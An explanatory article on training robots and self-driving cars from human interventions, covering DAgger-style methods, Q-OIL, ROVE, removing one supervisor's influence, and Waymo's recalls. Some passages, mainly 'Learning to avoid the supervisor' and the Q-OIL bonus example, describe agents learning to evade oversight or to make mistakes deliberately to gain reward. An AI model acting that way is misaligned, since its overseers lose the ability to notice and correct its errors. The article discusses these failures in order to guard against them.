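The proposed action is easy to omit because the vehicle never carries it out, but without it the entry looks like ordinary driving. The trigger shows whether the vehicle detected the problem or the supervisor had to notice it. The control field shows whether the software or a person was steering, so that no one credits the software with the person's steering. The sensor data should start well before the intervention, because Singh and colleagues' robot learned when to correct itself from the moments just before a person stepped in.

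California publishes a simple record of this kind every year. The latest, announced in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 and includes incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The number of takeovers alone is a poor measure of progress, since a company can reduce it by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may cut costs, but a robot that doesn't get the help it needs may be less safe or fail to finish its task.

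### What a debrief adds

The log records that the supervisor sent the vehicle past the van, but not why. Perhaps the van's driver waved the vehicle through. In a debrief, participants can establish the reason and consider alternatives, such as closing the street sooner. They can also examine errors that nobody interrupted, which by definition are not in an intervention record.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes how military teams typically sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution. A vehicle that mistakes a van for a wall has made a perception error, while one that recognises the van but misjudges the risk of passing it has made a decision-making error. The supervisor would make the same correction in both cases, but the software would need different repairs.

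There is reasonable evidence that debriefs help people. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. The evidence is weaker for people who supervise robots. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles. They then reviewed four moments from the run with an experimenter, including one when the vehicle needed no help, and supervised a second run.

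The average performance score rose from 8.7 to 10.4, and situation awareness rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, a borderline result. It made no reliable difference whether people reviewed a spoken description, a screen recording or a replay with coloured outlines showing who had been in control. Dallas and colleagues had no group that skipped the review, so people may have improved just because they had practised.

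Dodge and colleagues adapted the same method for judging an AI agent that played a strategy game. After every three of the agent's decisions, people were asked what should happen next, what did happen, why it happened, whether they would let the agent make these decisions for them, and what they would change. They had to say what they expected before seeing the result, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the agent's choice was obviously right.

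Dodge and colleagues ran two qualitative studies of how people assess an agent. Participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the agent's explanations to show that its predictions were wrong. The researchers didn't test whether the agent improved as a result.

The US Air Force has yet to work out how to debrief the uncrewed aircraft it plans to fly alongside fighter jets. Pflughoeft reports in *Aerospace America* that software engineers now search through code after demonstrations to find out what the aircraft did. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit preparing to use them, said this would not work in a pilots' debrief and that the key question is still "how do we debrief autonomy when it lands?" He would like to ask a language model what the aircraft did at a given time and place, and why.

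Gu and colleagues built a debriefing tool for people who play Minecraft with an AI teammate. It shows synchronised video from both players' viewpoints and a timeline of events, and a language model uses the game log to answer the person's questions. If the AI kept chopping wood when the team had plenty, the person can ask which phase of its plan it was in. Gu and colleagues planned a user study but reported no results. They also cite earlier work in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. A debriefing team would therefore need to check each answer against the log, especially when it sounds convincing.

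### From copying people to learning from corrections

The simplest way to train a control policy is to have it copy people, which researchers call behaviour cloning. With *D* for a set of recorded situations *s* and the actions *a* that people took in them, training minimises

loss = −average over *D* of log π(*a* | *s*).

The loss is small when the policy π assigns high probability to what people did. But careful drivers rarely get into the situations that follow a mistake. A vehicle that has learned only from good driving may have no examples of how to recover when it is half a metre off its line, so one small error can lead to others.

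Suppose the vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step, and never recovers once it does. On average, it will spend 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length almost quadruples the time it spends off course. If it recovered after a single step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the standard remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in 2011. It works in rounds:

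1. Train a policy on people's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have a person give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to *D*, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

The loss function stays the same, but *D* now includes the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes. Under suitable conditions, the total error then grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

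DAgger asks people to label a great many situations, including those the robot handles well. Later methods let a person watch and step in when they choose, and they differ in what they do with the result. HG-DAgger (2019) copies the corrections. SIRIUS (2023) copies both the corrections and the robot's own actions, but gives them different weights *w*:

loss = −average over *D* of *w* × log π(*a* | *s*).

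RLIF (2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible. It uses interventions as the reward signal by assigning a negative reward to whatever the robot did just before someone stepped in.

Suppose a vehicle stops behind a removal van on ten occasions that look the same to its software. The supervisor steps in twice and has it pass. The other eight times, nobody steps in and it waits.

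| Training method | What the vehicle learns |
|---|---|
| Copy all ten final actions equally | Pass 20% of the time |
| Copy all ten, counting each correction four times | Pass 50% of the time |
| Copy only the corrections | Always pass |
| Give −1 for an action that led to an intervention | Waiting is worth −0.2 on average, so prefer something else |

The penalty doesn't specify what the vehicle should do instead, so the vehicle might try reversing. No method in the table can establish why nobody stepped in on the other eight occasions. Waiting may have been right, or the supervisor may have been busy with another vehicle.

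### People correct late and imperfectly

Training a system to copy human corrections makes most sense if people step in at the moment of the mistake and then do the right thing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks.

Researchers judged each of a robot's actions with a separately trained policy that could estimate how likely the robot was to succeed from any position. The robot's actions when people stepped in were about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed for a while beforehand. The human corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations and often followed a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

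A training method should therefore treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus *b* for actions a person took, but a simple bonus is dangerous because it also rewards the robot for making the mistakes that lead to corrections.

Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of how valuable an action is. The first, *Q*, counts only the reward *r* for doing the task. The second, *Q*₊, adds the bonus. With *s*′ and *a*′ for the next situation and action, and γ for the discount on later rewards, the losses are

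loss for *Q* = average of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′))]²

loss for *Q*₊ = average of [*Q*₊(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + *b* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′))]²

where *b* is zero unless a person was in control. The policy then minimises

−average of *Q*₊(*s*, *a*) − λ × average over corrections of log π(*a* | *s*).

The last term copies the corrections, but only weakly, because λ is about 0.1. The loss for *Q*₊ uses the plain *Q* to value the next step, so the bonus can't propagate back to the action before the correction.

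For example, suppose a robot can reach for a pen correctly, which is worth 0.8, or knock it aside. If it knocks the pen aside, the corrective movement that follows is worth 0.6 for the task, plus a bonus of 0.5. The discount γ is 0.9. With a single estimate, knocking the pen aside would be worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.99, so the robot would learn to do it on purpose. With two estimates, it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the robot reaches correctly. In simulation, success with two estimates stayed stable across a fifty-fold range of bonuses, while success with one estimate fell as the bonus grew.

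On a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved an existing two-armed robot, which put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 attempts. With the best alternative method, it never did. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven attempts out of ten, compared with three.

These are good results for retraining, but one person provided all the interventions in the three single-arm tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues also note that they tested only tabletop work, where mistakes do little harm and the person watches one robot.

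### Taking over a humanoid robot

Corrections get worse when the machine is harder to control. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics unit of the carmaker XPENG and three universities, studied takeovers of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, they paused the robot. An operator in a motion-capture suit then matched its pose as closely as possible and took control of its whole body. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating or pulling the hands back.

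The team therefore split each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator was still getting used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage. The robot receives −1 for every step, 0 for finishing, and −500 when it fails or when the adaptation stage ends. A successful 100-step run scores about −100 without a takeover and about −600 with one.

From these scores, the software learns the value *V* of each situation. With *V̂* for the value that a recorded run suggests, the loss is

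loss = average of |τ − 1{*V̂* < *V*}| × (*V̂* − *V*)²,

where 1{*V̂* < *V*} is 1 if the run went worse than expected and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, both kinds of error count equally, and two runs scoring −100 and −600 give a value of −350. If τ is 0.9, good runs count nine times as much as bad ones and the value is −150. This makes the estimate reflect what a competent recovery can achieve, even when the data contain many clumsy ones. The robot then learns to favour the actions that improve its position most, whoever performed them.

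The robot's success rate at erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% over three rounds of operation, human takeovers and retraining, and its success rate at putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Training the robot simply to copy the takeovers worked worse on both tasks than training it on demonstrations alone, and the robot often picked up the operators' hesitation.

The evaluation was small, with 20 attempts at the whiteboard task and 30 at the toaster task. Additional demonstrations also improved the robot, so some of the gain could have come from more data. However, robots trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from mistakes. In one comparison, moving the penalty in the record from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover cut success at the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, because the operator's fumbling then counted as part of the recovery.

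### Removing one supervisor's influence

If a company discovers that one supervisor's corrections were bad, deleting them from the record may not undo their effect. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), three simulated users with different preferences took turns correcting a delivery robot, which retrained after each session. For example, one user preferred the lower of two gaps in a wall, while the others preferred the upper one. The researchers then reran the whole history without one user to see how the robot would have turned out.

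Deleting the user's corrections and retraining on the rest all at once produced a robot whose actions differed from the target robot's by 1.30 times as much as random variation in training would explain. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order reduced this ratio to 0.91, which is within random variation.

One-pass retraining was off on this task because it lost the order of the corrections, and the robot is influenced most by whatever it learned last. Pathak and Krishna also tested whether the error arose because the other users had been reacting to a robot the deleted user had already shaped. They had every user correct the original robot instead, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's, and one-pass retraining was still off by 1.30.

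The dependence between users does matter when people only nudge the robot. With α for the strength of the nudge, the recorded action is

*a* = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action.

Suppose the first user has taught the robot to put parcels down 10 cm too far left, and a second user nudges it back with a strength of 0.3. The record of the second user's correction shows a parcel 7 cm too far left. Deleting the first user's data leaves that error in the second user's data. For nudges of intermediate strength, none of the methods Pathak and Krishna tried recovered the target robot.

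Continuing to train without a bad supervisor removes most, but not always all, of their influence. In one test, the influence of a harmful user's preference for a particular gap shrank to 15% of its original strength and stayed there, because the software kept reusing that user's old corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections, the influence fell to 2%.

The log was also of limited use for assigning blame. It identified a single clearly harmful user among three in 85–95% of runs, but with six users who had random preferences, replaying the log without each user in turn ranked their influence no more accurately than counting their corrections did.

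The users were programs with fixed preferences, and the robots were simple simulations, so the percentages won't apply to a real fleet. But the study gives a reason to record the order of the training sessions and the random seeds as well as the corrections. This log also keeps the data of anyone who asks for removal, so the company has to delete that person's data from the log once it has rebuilt the robot.

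### Silence and fatigue

When a supervisor doesn't interrupt an action, that is weak evidence that the action was right. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. The supervisor sees a tenth of the decisions and corrects 80% of the errors among them. On average, they see two errors and correct 1.6, which leaves 18.4 uncorrected. If the training software labels every uncorrected decision as correct, it will use 92% of the fleet's errors as good examples.

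Recording whether anyone was watching each decision would help, because only about 0.4% of the decisions the supervisor watched without objecting were wrong, compared with 2% of those nobody saw. But if people mostly step in when progress stalls, as they did in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, even an attentive supervisor may stay silent when a vehicle drives without delay to the wrong house. Reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted decisions in each debrief would catch some of these errors and let the company estimate how many it is missing.

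Tired supervisors produce worse training data. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved a dangerous command 83% of the time when fresh and 95% of the time after many prompts. An agent trained to copy the tired testers' answers would learn to accept the command more often. This is an inference, since the experiment did not train an agent.

Moderate inattention may do little harm if several people correct the same machine. When Pathak and Krishna's simulated users noticed only 70% of the things they disliked, the harmful user's habit faded as much as it did with full attention. When they noticed only 40%, slightly more of the habit seemed to remain after four rounds, but the difference could have been due to chance. The simulated users missed things at random, but tired people may all miss the same subtle errors. A company could give less weight to answers given late in a shift,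 or use planted faults to measure how reliable each period's answers are.

### Learning to avoid the supervisor

Penalizing a machine for each intervention trains it to avoid interventions, which it can do either by making fewer mistakes or by making them where the supervisor is less likely to notice. Suppose a vehicle can take either of two streets. On the first, it makes a mistake on 5% of trips and the supervisor always steps in. On the second, it makes a mistake on 10% of trips, but the video link is poor and the supervisor catches only a fifth of them. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the average penalty per trip is 0.05 on the first street and 0.02 on the second. The vehicle will learn to prefer the second street, where it makes twice as many mistakes, even if it has no intention of hiding them.

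Orseau and Armstrong studied a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted a machine to learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, so that interruptions would give it no reason to act differently. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but half the time it rains and a person has to stop the robot and carry it indoors.

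Say that fetching is worth 10, sorting is worth 6 and an interrupted trip is worth nothing. A robot that averages over what actually happens will value going outside at 5, so it will stay indoors even when the weather is fine. Whether a robot makes this error depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, move the value of an action towards different targets:

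Sarsa: *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, next action actually taken)

Q-learning: *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, best available next action)

Once the robot is outside, the best available action is to fetch a box, even if a person then makes it stop. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning therefore values going outside at 10, while Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense. Sarsa isn't, but a simple change makes it so. The proof requires people to leave the robot alone often enough for it to keep learning what happens when no one interrupts it.

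The result depends on interruptions affecting only the robot's actions. If the designer also subtracts a point for every interruption, that penalty becomes part of the reward *r*, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the supervisor like any other method. Penalizing interruptions, as RLIF does, therefore sacrifices this protection for faster learning. ROVE's −500 penalty has the same weakness in principle, though a robot at a whiteboard has little chance to avoid its supervisor. The guarantee also applies to what the robot learns in the long run, so it may not hold during the first weeks of use.

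A safer approach is to penalise the mistake instead of the interruption. If the debrief shows that the vehicle misjudged a gap, developers can label every instance of that error in the training data, including those where no one stepped in. If the supervisor stopped the vehicle only to let a parade pass, there is nothing to penalise. This takes more human work per intervention, so it suits serious or frequent errors best.

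### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls show how hard it is to tell whether a software fix has permanently corrected a mistake on public roads. Waymo made these fixes after incidents and has not described them as retraining on interventions, so they can't show whether that kind of retraining works.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars as being in the bus's way, and they drove on. An improvement to one part of the software had made another part unsafe,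 which is a reason to test every new release on old situations, including ones that never caused trouble before.

Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. The police had issued no citation. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents in November after a software update. The update took almost two weeks, so some of these cars may not have received it yet. Two more incidents followed in January. In one of them, the car had stopped correctly, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The recall had fixed a different cause of the same mistake. If Waymo had retrained the car on the worker's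 answer without checking the outcome, it would have taught the car to pass stopped school buses.

The freeway incidents followed a similar pattern. The table's events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

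| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. |
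| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

The April and May incidents looked alike but had at least partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible work zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered one.

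A spokesperson for California's motor vehicle department told KQED that the November incidents came after those corrective measures. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Both descriptions could be accurate. Incidents occurred on three days in the five weeks before the May restriction, while more than four months passed between the return to freeways and the next reported entry into a work zone, so the update may have helped. But nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period, which Waymo's recall report doesn't include.

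*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California freeways. This is slow to prove when mistakes are rare. A car that wrongly enters one closure in 1,000 has a 74% chance of handling 300 in a row without a mistake, and that chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 closures. Replaying recorded closures in a simulator is faster, but it tests only the kinds of closure the company has already recorded.

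Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If it records every closure those cars meet, as well as every time the specialist steps in, it can calculate how often the software would have gone wrong. The specialists will sometimes step in before it is clear what the car would have done, so Waymo also needs to record the path the car had planned.
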